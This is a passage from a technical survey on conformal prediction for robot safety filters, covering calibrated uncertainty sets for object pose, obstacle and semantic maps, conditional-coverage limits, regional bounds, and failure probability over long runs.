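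Tang, Lasserre and Yang (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception*, start from a series of relaxations whose ellipsoids converge to the smallest ellipsoid that contains the set. They found this too demanding for modern perception problems, so their more practical method fixes the ellipsoid's shape in advance. For object poses, that shape is a ball.

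*CLOSURE* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses random walks on a graphics processor to find many poses on the boundary of S, then computes the smallest ball around them. This takes about 0.19 seconds on LineMOD Occlusion, 398 times faster than Tang and colleagues' method. On average, the ball is 92.8% of the size of Tang and colleagues' ball, so theirs is at most slightly larger than necessary. But *CLOSURE*'s ball is only guaranteed to contain the sampled poses. Part of S may lie outside it, so a filter that relied on this ball alone would lose the coverage guarantee.

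Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, optimise the shape of an ellipsoid that is certain to contain S. They write the conditions for S as xᵀA_i x ≤ 0 and xᵀQ_j x = 0, where x contains the pose and a constant 1. An ellipsoid has the form xᵀWx ≤ 0. They look for multipliers μ_j and non-negative λ_i such that, for every x,

xᵀWx ≤ Σ λ_i xᵀA_i x + Σ μ_j xᵀQ_j x.

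For a pose in S, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the left-hand side is too, and the pose lies in the ellipsoid. A convex program finds the smallest ellipsoid for which such multipliers exist. Higher-order versions replace the multipliers with polynomials, which gives tighter ellipsoids but takes longer. The table gives average run times on LineMOD Occlusion.

| Method | First order | Second order |
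|---|---|---|
| Shaikewitz and colleagues | 0.039 s | 0.55 s |
| Yang and Pavone | 0.24 s | 3.7 s |
| Tang and colleagues | – | 36.5 s |

The last figure is partly due to a slower MATLAB implementation. Finding the keypoints takes another 0.05 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot would travel about 9 cm while computing Shaikewitz and colleagues' first-order ellipsoid and 60 cm while computing the second-order one. The filter must subtract this distance from the clearance.

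The position ellipsoid had a median volume of 2.7 litres at first order and 0.29 litres at second order. A 0.29-litre ellipsoid that extends 2 cm from its centre sideways and vertically would extend 17 cm from its centre in depth. The ellipsoids improved on balls much more clearly for position than for rotation, where Yang and Pavone's second-order bounds were about as good.

These volumes do not carry a 90% guarantee for the pose, because Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately at α = 0.1. With ten keypoints, the union bound then gives only a lower bound of 0 on the pose set's coverage. On three data sets, S contained the true pose in only 56.5%, 68.5% and 72.9% of images. The first-order ellipsoids contained it in 86.5–91.1%, but only because they are larger than S. Shaikewitz and colleagues conclude that the pose set generally has less than 1 − α coverage, contrary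 to Yang and Pavone's claim. Their conclusion is true of separate calibration but not of Yang and Pavone's joint score. An engineer can restore the guarantee by combining the joint score with the ellipsoid method, but the ellipsoids will be larger.

### Synthetic calibration images and empty sets

Calibration needs images with accurate pose labels, which are easy to generate with computer graphics but hard to obtain in places such as orbit. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) applied Yang and Pavone's method to a spacecraft with 11 keypoints. They calibrated it on synthetic images and tested it on photographs of a mock-up under diffuse light and under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. They then recalibrated it on synthetic images that an image-translation network had made to look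 like the photographs. The translation leaves the geometry unchanged, so the pose labels remain valid. The table shows the percentage of photographs with each outcome at α = 0.1.

| Light | Calibration images | True pose in set | Empty set | Non-empty set without true pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Synthetic | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Diffuse | Translated | 93.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Direct | Synthetic | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |
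| Direct | Translated | 92.9 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

A filter needs a special rule for empty sets. If it accepts any command that is safe for every pose in S, it will accept every command when S is empty. An empty set means that at least one keypoint lies outside its disc, so the robot should slow down or stop. The cases in the last column are more dangerous because nothing in the output reveals the error.

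Translation restored the target coverage here, but without a formal guarantee. Any remaining loss of coverage depends on how much the scores of translated and real images differ, which Chenni and colleagues cannot measure without labelled photographs. They also trained the translation network on the test photographs, without their labels, which is a favourable case. The discs became much larger. In two example photographs, the median radius rose from about 11 px to between 86 and 111 px. In the crate example, a radius of 100 px would mean the crate 2 m away could be as close as 0.46 m, so the robot would have to stop immediately.

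### Symmetry, hidden keypoints and inexact models

The egg box in LineMOD Occlusion looks almost the same after a half turn. Yang and Pavone suspect that the annotators did not label its orientation consistently. The keypoints distinguish the two orientations, so a correct detection can count as a large error. The prediction regions for the egg box were about ten times larger than those for the other objects, and most of its rotation bounds were 180°.

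The two orientations are equivalent for collision avoidance because the object occupies the same space in both. An engineer could therefore calculate the score for each orientation and keep the smaller one. With probability at least 1 − α, the pose set would then contain at least one of the equivalent true poses, which is enough for the filter to avoid the object.

If another object hides a keypoint, the heatmap should spread out, giving a large disc that barely restricts the pose. The set of possible poses then depends mostly on the other keypoints. This fails if the network assigns a high probability to a wrong pixel, and the guarantee accounts for such errors only at the rate they occur in the calibration data.

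The method also assumes that the 3D model has the right dimensions. Suppose the crate is 0.14 m wide but the model is 0.2 m wide. If the keypoints appear 60 px apart, the robot again calculates a range of 1.5 to 3 m, but the crate is only 1.4 m away. The true pose lies outside S even though the network located both keypoints perfectly.

Calibration can account for such errors if the engineer measures the crate's pose independently and projects the model's keypoints at that pose to obtain y_k. At 1.4 m, the oversized model's keypoints would be 86 px apart, so each detection would count as wrong by 13 px, which would raise the score. The resulting bound covers new crates if their dimensions vary in the same way as the calibration crates' dimensions.

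### From single images to an approaching robot

Yang and Pavone, Shaikewitz and colleagues, and Chenni and colleagues tested their sets on recorded images, so no controller acted on the sets. Yang and Pavone justify exchangeability by noting that the team that collected the data took at most one image from each of many evenly spaced viewpoints. A robot approaching a crate instead takes many similar images along one path. One of Shaikewitz and colleagues' data sets is a drone's video of a remote-controlled car, but they drew the calibration images at random from the same video, so the coverage they measured is weak evidence of coverage on the next flight.

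For a closed-loop test, an engineer could assign each approach the largest of its image scores, as for other rollouts, so that the guarantee covers every pose set in a new approach under the same controller. If the crate is stationary and the robot's motion is known, the filter can combine the sets. In the crate example, the first image gives a distance of 1.5 to 3 m. After the robot has driven 1 m toward the crate, the second gives 0.86 to 1.2 m, so the crate is 1.86 to 2.2 m from the starting point.

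## Navigation with learned maps of obstacles and free space

A robot that crosses a room builds its map from hundreds of images, and a bound calibrated on single images does not cover the whole journey. If the corridor robot's detector misses a glass table from one viewpoint in twenty, it finds the table from a randomly chosen viewpoint with probability 0.95. But the planner determines the viewpoints when it chooses the route. If every short route to the goal passes the bad viewpoint, the detector makes this error on every drive.

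Planning also tends to select such errors. The planner searches for the shortest route through free space, and a route through a table that is missing from the map appears shorter than the way around it. One false patch of free space can therefore cause a collision even if the rest of the map is correct, while a false obstacle usually leads only to a detour.

### One score per room

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, treat a whole room as one calibration example. Let O be the space that obstacles actually occupy, and let Ô_v(q) be the space inside the 3D boxes predicted from viewpoint v after every side has moved outwards by q. The room's score is the smallest margin that works from every sampled viewpoint:

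s = min{q : O ⊆ Ô_v(q) for every v}.

If the predicted box falls 10 cm short of a cabinet's far side when seen from the door and 35 cm short from the window, and no other viewpoint is worse, the score is 35 cm. If the detector misses an obstacle, another box has to grow to cover it, so a missed chair whose far edge is 2 m from the nearest box gives the room a score of at least 2 m.

In an extended version of the paper, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) use the stricter conformal threshold with confidence 1 − δ, where δ = 0.01. With 400 rooms and a target of 90%, the Beta distribution then sets q to the 374th smallest score instead of the 361st.

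### From correct maps to a collision bound

With probability at least 1 − α, a new room's score is at most q, and the enlarged boxes then contain every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. The score depends on the room, the detector and the list of viewpoints, but not on the planner. An engineer can therefore change the planner without recalibrating and needs no Lipschitz budget for policy-induced shift. The disadvantage is that q must be large enough for the worst viewpoint in the room, even if the robot never goes there.

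The robot can use this joint guarantee to shrink the blocked space as it moves. After each image, a filter keeps a point marked as occupied only if both the old map and the new prediction mark it so. If the prediction from the first image marks the corridor as occupied from 2 to 3.5 m and the second from 2.8 to 4.2 m, only 2.8 to 3.5 m remains blocked. When the room's score is at most q, every prediction contains the obstacle, so their intersection does too, and even a hundred images add no further failure probability. If the boxes were calibrated separately for each image, every intersection would be another chance to erase a real obstacle.

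The calibration counts only obstacles visible from each viewpoint, not those hidden behind others, so the map labels space as occupied, known free or unknown. The floor behind a cabinet, for example, stays unknown until an image shows it.

A safe planner keeps the robot within known free space and always leaves it enough space to stop there. In a room whose score is at most q, known free space contains no obstacles, so the robot cannot hit one. Collisions can happen only in the other rooms, which make up at most a fraction α of the population, with 99% confidence in the calibration set. This guarantee depends on the robot knowing its position and following its plan, so a learned dynamics model would again need its own margin.

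### What sampled viewpoints leave out

Because no one can check every viewpoint in a room, Mei and colleagues calibrate on a fixed set of states from a sampling-based planner. Any planner could then use these states. Dixit and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 sampled viewpoints. If these were 2,000 positions spread evenly over a 6 by 8 m room, they would be about 15 cm apart, and further apart if they also had to cover different camera directions.

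The proof does not cover images taken between the samples. A detector's output can change abruptly over a few centimetres, for instance when a pillar starts to hide half of a chair. If the samples are independent random draws, the probability that another random viewpoint in the same room needs a larger margin than all 2,000 samples is at most 1/2,001. This is reassuring for a robot that wanders at random, but a planner may choose such a viewpoint because the detector misses an obstacle there and a shorter route looks free. One remedy is to update the map only with images taken at the calibrated viewpoints.

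### Simulated rooms

The simulations used 3DETR, a neural network that predicts 3D boxes from point clouds, with 400 calibration rooms and 100 test rooms. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with the uncalibrated detector, a detector fine-tuned on the calibration rooms, and a conformal method that does not account for how the planner changes the viewpoints. Mei and colleagues report that calibration reduced misdetection by 70% compared with uncalibrated models. The baselines' misdetections led to collisions, while the calibrated system had no collisions. Across simulation and trials with a four-legged robot, safety improved by up to 40% and task completion fell modestly.

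If a robot had no collisions in 100 rooms, its collision probability would be below 3% with 95% confidence. The theory guarantees only that this probability is at most α. Robots often do better because a cabinet corner that the error bound doesn't cover matters only if the route passes it. The comparison with fine-tuning is informative because both methods use the same rooms. Fine-tuning can make errors rarer, but it doesn't show how large the remaining errors are.

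Boxes fit many obstacles badly. An L-shaped counter with two 3 m sides and a depth of 0.6 m covers 3.2 m² of floor, but its box covers 9 m². Mei and colleagues therefore also calibrate NU-MCC, a network that completes the shape of a scene from a partial view by predicting the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. Every point with a predicted distance of up to q counts as occupied, so the occupied region grows with q, as the boxes do. The room's score is the largest distance predicted, from any sampled viewpoint, at a point that is actually occupied. With this model, the robot reached its goal 46% more often than with calibrated boxes in challenging rooms, still without collisions.

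### Occupancy grids and depth images

Many robots divide the floor into cells and estimate the probability that each is occupied. A planner must treat each cell as either free or occupied, so an engineer chooses a probability threshold. *Layered Safety* (2026) builds a barrier filter on such a map and applies the threshold with hysteresis, which prevents cells with probabilities near the threshold from flickering between free and occupied. However, hysteresis does not limit how often an obstacle is marked as free.

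*Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson, 2026) replaces the threshold with a set of labels for each location, which is marked free, occupied or undecided. The set should exclude the true label with probability at most α. Several robots share their results because each sees only part of the building. In a simulated 20 by 30 m workspace, one robot's map ranked a random occupied location above a random free one 80% of the time, and the combined map from five robots did so 95% of the time.

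When results from d robots are combined, each robot rules out a label only at the stricter level α/d. It sends d/α if it rules the label out and zero otherwise, and the receiver drops the label if the average reaches 1/α. With five robots and α = 0.05, a single 100 brings the average to 20, which is just enough to drop the label. If the label is correct, the expected average is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the average reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05. In this simple form, the rule is equivalent to the union bound. Mahajan and colleagues can also reduce a robot's number where its predictions are uncertain, which leaves more locations undecided.

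Successive laser scans are similar, so they are not exchangeable. The theorem therefore assumes that each robot has a valid upper limit on its own error rate, estimated from further scans. If the limit is too low, reducing the numbers where predictions are uncertain can still restore the target coverage. Mahajan and colleagues prove this for the case where a robot's error rate grows at most exponentially with its predicted uncertainty and the reduction is at least as steep.

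Coverage per location is also a weak guarantee for collision avoidance. Only about 5% of the locations in this workspace are occupied, so a map that marks everything as free is correct for about 95% of them. An engineer can instead calibrate only on occupied locations, which limits the fraction of them that the map marks as free. A guarantee for a whole route still requires a score for the whole map. A collision filter also has to treat undecided locations as occupied, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that these make up a significant part of the map.

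*MonoMPC* (2025) estimates depth from a single colour camera and feeds it to a trained model that predicts a distribution of worst-case clearances. This distribution has a coverage guarantee only if an engineer also calibrates it on held-out rooms. A simple score for each room would be the largest ratio of estimated to true distance over all pixels and viewpoints. If the calibrated bound q is 1.25, an obstacle estimated at 4 m is at least 3.2 m away. However, a pixel on the edge of a cabinet 2 m away may get the depth of the wall 6 m away, which gives the whole room a score of 3. Replacing each pixel's depth with the smallest value among its neighbours before scoring removes many of these errors, but makes every obstacle slightly wider.

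### Maps that also name the obstacles

Some robots must keep farther from people than from trees. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrate a map that gives each observed cell a probability for every class. An environment's score is the largest value of 1 − p over all observed cells, time steps and paths, where p is the probability given to the cell's true class. In a new environment, each cell keeps every class whose probability is at least 1 − q, where q is the threshold calibrated from these scores, and the planner uses the largest safety distance for any class kept. If a person stands half hidden by a tree, the cell may keep both labels, so the robot stays 4 m away instead of 0.5 m.

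They used 50 simulated outdoor environments for calibration, with ten random paths in each, and tested on about 60 more. With δ = 0.1, a 95% target requires at least 45 calibration environments, and q is the largest of the 50 scores. The first baseline in the table treats the map's probabilities as correct, and the second uses only the most likely class. The third column counts runs in which every observed cell kept its true class throughout.

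| Method | Target | All classes covered | Successful missions | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities as given | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities as given | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Probabilities as given | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
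| Most likely class | – | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The conformal maps came close to all three coverage targets, and the shortfall at 95% is within sampling error. The difference in successful missions at 95%, about three in 60, could also be due to chance, but the difference at 90% is too large for chance to explain.

Increasing the number of calibration paths from one to 20 left coverage at 88–90% for a 90% target, but routes grew from 64 to 77 m. Ten or 20 paths are only a small fraction of all possible paths, so the formal guarantee for every path does not apply. The test shows only that the sample was adequate for routes like those this planner took.

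The guarantee also does not cover objects that return no measurement. Sundarsingh and colleagues treat unmeasured cells within sensor range as free, which assumes a sensor that covers all directions. Their simulated camera had only a 90° field of view, although they saw no failures from this.

### Moving obstacles, unfamiliar rooms and closed passages

Intersecting maps over time is valid only if nothing moves. Suppose the corridor robot has marked a stretch of floor as free and a person then steps onto it. Even if the detector finds the person, the intersection discards the detection because the old map does not mark that floor as occupied. So a robot that shares a room with people has to handle them outside this filter, for instance with calibrated predictions of their motion.

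The guarantee also applies only to rooms from the same population as the calibration rooms. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this by placing one to ten trees at random, instead of nine in fixed rows, and changing the light from midday to dusk and dawn. With a 90% target, coverage fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and successful missions from 96.7% to 93.4%. Mei and colleagues recommend calibrating in real rooms or in simulations built from real data, but this helps only if the data include the kinds of rooms where the robot will work.

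A valid margin can also leave the robot without a path. A robot 0.4 m wide has 0.25 m of clearance on each side in a 0.9 m doorway, so if the detector places both door posts exactly, a q above 0.25 m closes the doorway. More images do not help in that case, because every enlarged box extends the same distance into the opening. The intersection of the boxes shrinks only when predictions from different viewpoints err in different directions.

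When Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot finds no route, it explores to collect measurements that may rule out some classes. Their proof assumes that this succeeds after finitely many attempts. If it does not, they suggest lowering the required success rate until a route appears. Choosing the rate after seeing the map invalidates the guarantee at that rate, but an engineer can fix the lowest acceptable rate in advance. The label sets for higher rates contain those for lower ones, so if the sets at the lowest rate contain the true classes, the others do too. The robot may then switch between the permitted rates, and the guarantee at the lowest rate holds for the whole run.

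## Average coverage, worst cases and errors near the safety boundary

A conformal margin holds for a fraction 1 − α of examples, but the errors in the rest can be any size. Robust control, an older approach to inaccurate models, assumes an error bound r that holds for every state and command, and the filter never fails if that assumption is true.

### Two sources for the same margin

Robust and conformal bounds enter the barrier condition in the same place, so a filter with a margin of 0.1 m/s behaves the same whichever method produced the margin. Justifying a robust bound requires an argument that covers untested states, while a conformal bound requires calibration runs that resemble deployment.

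If a robust bound is too small at some state the robot visits, the theorem no longer applies, and the engineer has no bound on the probability of failure. A conformal guarantee allows for such errors in up to a fraction α of runs. But if deployment differs from calibration, the fraction of runs with errors can exceed α by an amount the engineer usually cannot calculate.

In both cases, if the actual error reaches e > r and ∇h has length 1, h can fall to −(e − r)/γ but no further, as long as the filter can still find a permitted command. An engineer can use this limit to combine the two approaches. Suppose calibration gives the corridor robot a drift bound of q = 0.1 m/s at α = 0.05, and physics rules out any drift above 0.4 m/s. With γ = 1 per second and a margin of q, the robot stays behind the half-metre line in at least 95% of runs. In the others it crosses the line by at most 30 cm, so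 it remains at least 20 cm from the wall, provided it can reverse at 0.4 m/s.

Some bounds that engineers call worst-case are estimated from data. If an engineer takes the largest error in 200 runs and adds 20%, the filter treats the result as a worst case, but nothing guarantees that future errors will stay below it. The next run's error exceeds the largest of the 200 with a probability of up to 1/201, and how much the extra 20% reduces this probability is unknown without an assumption about the error distribution.

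The next run's score can exceed the largest of n calibration scores with probability 1/(n + 1), so a finite conformal bound at α = 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999 runs. At 30 seconds each, these would take 347 days of continuous running. About three million runs are needed for 95% confidence that the bound from the particular calibration set drawn meets this error rate. An engineer who assumes an error distribution needs far fewer runs, but the bound then depends on that assumption. For Gaussian errors, the bound at α = 10⁻⁶ is about 2.5 times the bound at α = 0.05, and for double-exponential errors it is about 4.6 times. A sample of 200 runs provides almost no evidence about which distribution is right that far into the tail.

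### When physics supplies a bound

If no floor in a building slopes by more than 1 in 50, gravity changes the robot's acceleration by less than 0.2 m/s². The earlier barrier function has just enough reserve for this, because it assumes braking of 0.8 m/s² for a robot capable of 1 m/s². A maximum payload or motor speed can provide similar bounds. These bounds also hold on floors where the robot has never driven.

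Learned perception rarely has such a limit. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that worst-case bounds on perception error may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. If the corridor robot's network can output any distance from 0 to 10 m, the only certain bound on its error is 10 m, and with that margin the robot can never move forward. Worst-case bounds on motion can also be too loose, because they assume that every disturbance reaches its limit in the worst direction at the same time.

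Robust control is therefore preferable when physics gives a bound tight enough for the robot to still do its task, especially if a single failure would be catastrophic. Conformal prediction is useful for components without such a bound, and it bases its margin on observed errors. A filter can combine the two, such as a physical bound on the drift from the slope and a conformal bound on the estimation error, in which case only the conformal bound contributes to the failure probability.

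### Errors concentrated near the wall

If 5% of examples lie close to an obstacle and the error exceeds the bound on all of them, coverage can still be 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

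Suppose the corridor robot's camera estimates distance to within 5 cm, except in the last metre before the wall, where it sees only blank plaster and every estimate is 30 cm too long. An engineer picks one random instant from each of 1,000 drives, and 40 of them fall in that last metre. At α = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest score, which is at most 5 cm. With a 5 cm margin, the filter stops the robot at an estimated 0.55 m from the wall, when the true distance is 0.25 m. Every drive that the filter stops at the wall therefore ends inside the forbidden strip, even though the bound covers 96% of the sampled instants.

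If a region contains a fraction p of the examples, miscoverage within it can be as high as α/p, or 100% if p is smaller than α. The stricter threshold that holds with confidence 1 − δ does not remove this problem because, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) points out, such guarantees still average over the test points.

Scoring each drive by its largest error helps if most drives approach the wall. Each of those drives then has a score of at least 30 cm, so q is also at least 30 cm, and the robot stops at or before the line. But coverage is still an average, now over drives instead of instants. If only 3% of drives approach the wall, q can remain at 5 cm, and all of those drives fail.

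Even when the rollout maximum gives a large enough margin at the wall, the robot has to use that margin everywhere. A 30 cm margin may keep the robot from passing through a doorway halfway down the corridor, where the estimates are accurate to 5 cm. An engineer would prefer a bound q(x) that is large near the wall and small elsewhere, with coverage of at least 1 − α at every state.

### Why no useful method covers every state

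*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that, when the state varies continuously, no method can guarantee both finite error bounds and coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every state without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that a method with this coverage for every possible distribution must return an infinite bound with probability at least 1 − α.

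Suppose a method returns a finite bound everywhere in a five-metre corridor after 200 calibration examples. If examples are spread evenly along the corridor, one in 5,000 falls in any given strip of floor 1 mm wide, so there is a 96% chance that the calibration set contains none from that strip. Suppose a second corridor differs only in this strip, where the errors are a thousand times larger than the bound. In 96% of cases both corridors produce the same data, so the method returns the same bound for both, which is too small for the second corridor's strip. To be valid in the second corridor, the method must usually return an enormous bound for the strip in the first corridor as well. The errors can be arbitrarily large and the strip can be anywhere, so no finite bound is large enough.

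The result does not apply to a state that recurs exactly, such as a charging dock where every drive begins, because the engineer can calibrate on examples from that state alone. It also does not rule out methods that make further assumptions. Yang and colleagues' LiDAR bound holds at each fixed state because they make a Lipschitz assumption. This assumption excludes the imagined strip, but robust control also needs that kind of knowledge.

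If the model error is a deterministic function of state and command, a given bound either always holds or always fails at each state and command. Coverage of 95% at every state and command then means coverage of 100%, which is as strong as a worst-case bound.

Barber and colleagues consider requiring coverage only in groups that contain at least a fraction p of the examples. Calibrating at αp instead of α achieves this, because if at most αp of all examples exceed the bound, then at most a fraction α of any such group can. For α = 0.05 and p = 0.1, this means 99.5% coverage overall and at least 199 calibration examples. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that works for every such group and every distribution can do much better. When the state varies continuously, such a method's average interval width is at least 1 − α times the smallest width possible at coverage 1 − αp with full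 knowledge of the distribution.

### Separate bounds for regions

Useful guarantees are possible if the engineer chooses the regions in advance. The simplest method computes a separate conformal bound from the examples in each region. Vovk proves that coverage is then at least 1 − α in every region, and Lei and Wasserman call this property local validity. A safety filter has to use the estimated state to determine the region, since it has no access to the true state.

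Vovk tested the method on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for all email, the average error rates over eight random splits of the data were 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each class, both rates were about 5.1%.

At α = 0.05, each region needs at least 19 examples. If 5% of random examples fall near the wall, the engineer needs about 380 in total to get 19 there. Vovk advises having at least about 100 examples in a typical category, which would require about 2,000 in total. Coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points for 19 examples and 2.1 for 100. The engineer can save effort by deliberately collecting 100 examples near the wall, because the method does not require the regions to appear in their natural proportions. However, the examples within each region must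 resemble those in deployment.

The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each of six variables into five intervals gives 15,625 regions, which need almost 300,000 examples even at the minimum of 19 each. A guarantee for a whole run must also cover every region the robot enters. If it enters five, the union bound requires α = 0.01 in each, which raises the minimum per region from 19 to 99. Waite and colleagues therefore use optimisation to choose a few regions that keep the reachable sets small.

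### Scaled errors and quantile regression

A second approach trains a model σ(x) to predict the likely size of the error at each state. The score is the actual error divided by σ(x), and the margin is q times σ(x). If σ is 2 cm in most of the corridor and 15 cm near the wall, q = 2 gives margins of 4 and 30 cm. This approach needs no more calibration examples than a single bound, but the training data for σ must include enough examples near the wall.

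The guarantee still holds only on average over states. If σ is 5 cm near the wall instead of 15 cm, the margin there is 10 cm, and the error of every estimate in the last metre again exceeds it. Coverage is equal everywhere only if the scaled errors have the same distribution at every state.

Quantile regression trains a model to predict the bound directly, using an asymmetric penalty. For a 95% bound, the penalty is 0.95 for each centimetre the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each centimetre it is too high. At a single state, the average penalty is lowest when the prediction equals the 95% quantile of the error. Lindemann and colleagues use the same penalty to write the ordinary conformal bound as a linear program.

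Conformal calibration then corrects the trained model. The score is the actual error minus the predicted quantile, and the filter adds q to each new prediction. Suppose the model in the corridor example predicts 4 cm in most places but only 20 cm near the wall. The scores are at most 1 cm for the 960 distant instants and 10 cm for the 40 near ones, so q is at most 1 cm. The margin near the wall is therefore no more than 21 cm, and the robot still ends at least 9 cm inside the forbidden strip, which is better than the 25 cm with a single bound but still unsafe. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, observe that methods of this kind have at most weak guarantees for individual states, and only as the amount of data grows without limit.

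### Coverage over overlapping groups

Gibbs and colleagues start from an equivalent definition of coverage at every state. It holds with probability exactly 1 − α at each state when

E[f(x)(C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where C is 1 if the bound covers the error and 0 otherwise. Requiring this only for the constant function f = 1 gives ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition gives coverage in that group. The engineer can therefore choose a finite list of groups and require the condition for those alone.

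The groups may overlap. The threshold for a state is the sum of one number for each group it belongs to, and the method fits these numbers by quantile regression on the calibration scores. An engineer might choose ten groups, such as "near a wall", "in the dark" and "driving fast". Calibrating every combination separately would require 1,024 regions. The overlapping groups require only ten coverage conditions, one per group, but these don't guarantee coverage in combinations, so the bound may still fail too often when the robot is both near a wall and in the dark.

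The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, and of at most

1 − α + |G|/((n + 1)P(group)),

where |G| is the number of groups. For ten groups, the rarest of which contains 5% of examples, the last term is about 20 percentage points with 1,000 calibration examples. Coverage in that group could then be 100%, with a much larger margin than necessary. Limiting the excess to one point takes about 20,000 examples. A randomised version gives exact coverage for any sample size.

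These figures describe averages over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds with high confidence for the calibration set actually drawn. Its bound on the coverage error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples, and inversely proportional to the group's probability. A group ten times rarer therefore needs about 100 times as many examples for the same bound.

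The list of groups can also be infinite, as long as it is not too rich. Barber and colleagues define groups of similar examples as balls around any point. In a few dimensions, enough data can give useful coverage over all balls that contain a fraction p of the examples. But if there are at least 2n + 1 dimensions, they prove that no method can do meaningfully better than calibrating at αp. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 dimensions, so this limit applies even with 150,000 calibration images. Defining groups by distance, speed or brightness is more practical.

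### A follower that keeps its leader in view

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, use regional bounds in a barrier filter. One robot follows another around an oval track and has to keep the leader in view, between 0.3 and 3 m away and within 0.76 radians (about 44°) of straight ahead. A depth camera measures the distance, and a neural network estimates the leader's bearing as one of 21 angles. Estimation errors are much larger near the edge of the view than in the middle.

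The barrier value h is the smallest remaining distance to any of the four limits, in metres or radians. Suganda and Hu define a high-risk region where the estimated h is below 0.1, a medium-risk region from 0.1 to 0.45, and a low-risk region above that. A calibration run's score for each region it enters is its largest estimation error there. They compute the bounds from 450 runs, with α = 0.01 for the high-risk region, 0.10 for the medium-risk region and 0.45 for the low-risk region. The filter reduces the margin gradually after the robot enters a safer region, to avoid sudden changes.

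They ran each controller 100 times in Gazebo, a robot simulator.

| Margin | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Low-risk bound everywhere (α = 0.45) | 23% |
| High-risk bound everywhere (α = 0.01) | 73% |
| Separate bound for each region | 95% |

The low-risk bound was too small near the edge of the view. The high-risk bound was often so large that the filter's quadratic program had no solution, even when the leader was in the middle of the view. The regional method succeeded in 95 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 98% for its true success rate. Its advantage over the other three methods is therefore too large to be due to chance.

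However, Suganda and Hu did not compare regional calibration with an ordinary conformal bound on each run's largest error over all regions. That bound would probably be closer to the high-risk bound than to the low-risk one, because the largest errors occur near the edge, but at α = 0.05 it might be small enough to avoid some of the infeasible cases. The study shows that a bound from one region works badly in the others, but not how much regional calibration improves on the ordinary bound.

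The formal guarantee is only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%. Suganda and Hu explain that this figure counts every error above the bound as a safety failure, although most such errors in the middle of the view are harmless. They also state the guarantee for runs that enter a particular set of regions, but their calibration does not support this, because the score for each region averages over all runs that enter it, and the failures may be concentrated in runs that also enter the other two.

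An engineer could get a stronger guarantee from the same filter. In the low-risk region the estimated h is at least 0.45, so the leader can be out of view only if the estimation error exceeds 0.45. The probability of an error that large could replace the 45% failure rate in the sum. If it were 1%, the guarantee would rise from 44% to 88%. The engineer would need to check this probability, because an estimate that places the leader safely in the middle when it is actually leaving the view counts as a low-risk error, and the calibration allows low-risk errors to exceed their bound in 45% of runs.

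The proof also assumes that the filter can keep the tightened h non-negative at the estimated state. The quadratic program assumes the estimate moves smoothly with the robots, but the estimated bearing jumps by about 4.4° (0.077 radians) when the network switches to a neighbouring angle. When the tightened h is close to zero, one jump can make it negative before the filter can react. Jahanshahi and Chen's method allows for such jumps by treating corrections to the estimate as a disturbance, which requires a larger margin.

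## Safety over long runs

Forward invariance must hold for all future time, so its discrete-time proof by induction requires the model error to stay within the margin at every step. If the error stays within the margin only with probability 1 − α at each step, the probability of at least one violation can grow with the number of steps.

### A separate bound for each step

Suppose the corridor robot drives for 60 seconds, its filter runs 20 times a second, and its margin is a conformal bound calibrated on single instants at α = 0.01. The run has 1,200 steps, and the error exceeds the bound at 12 of them on average. The union bound on the probability that this happens at least once is 1,200 × 0.01 = 12, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the errors were independent and the bound covered exactly 99% of them, it would hold throughout the run with probability 0.99^1200,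 or about 6 in a million.

Real errors are rarely independent, so the true probability can be very different. For example, one run in 100 might take place on a wet floor where every error exceeds the bound, while the other 99 have no such errors. Alternatively, every run might cross the same wet patch for 12 steps and exceed the bound only there. Coverage at a random instant is 99% in both cases, but the bound holds throughout 99% of runs in the first case and throughout none in the second.

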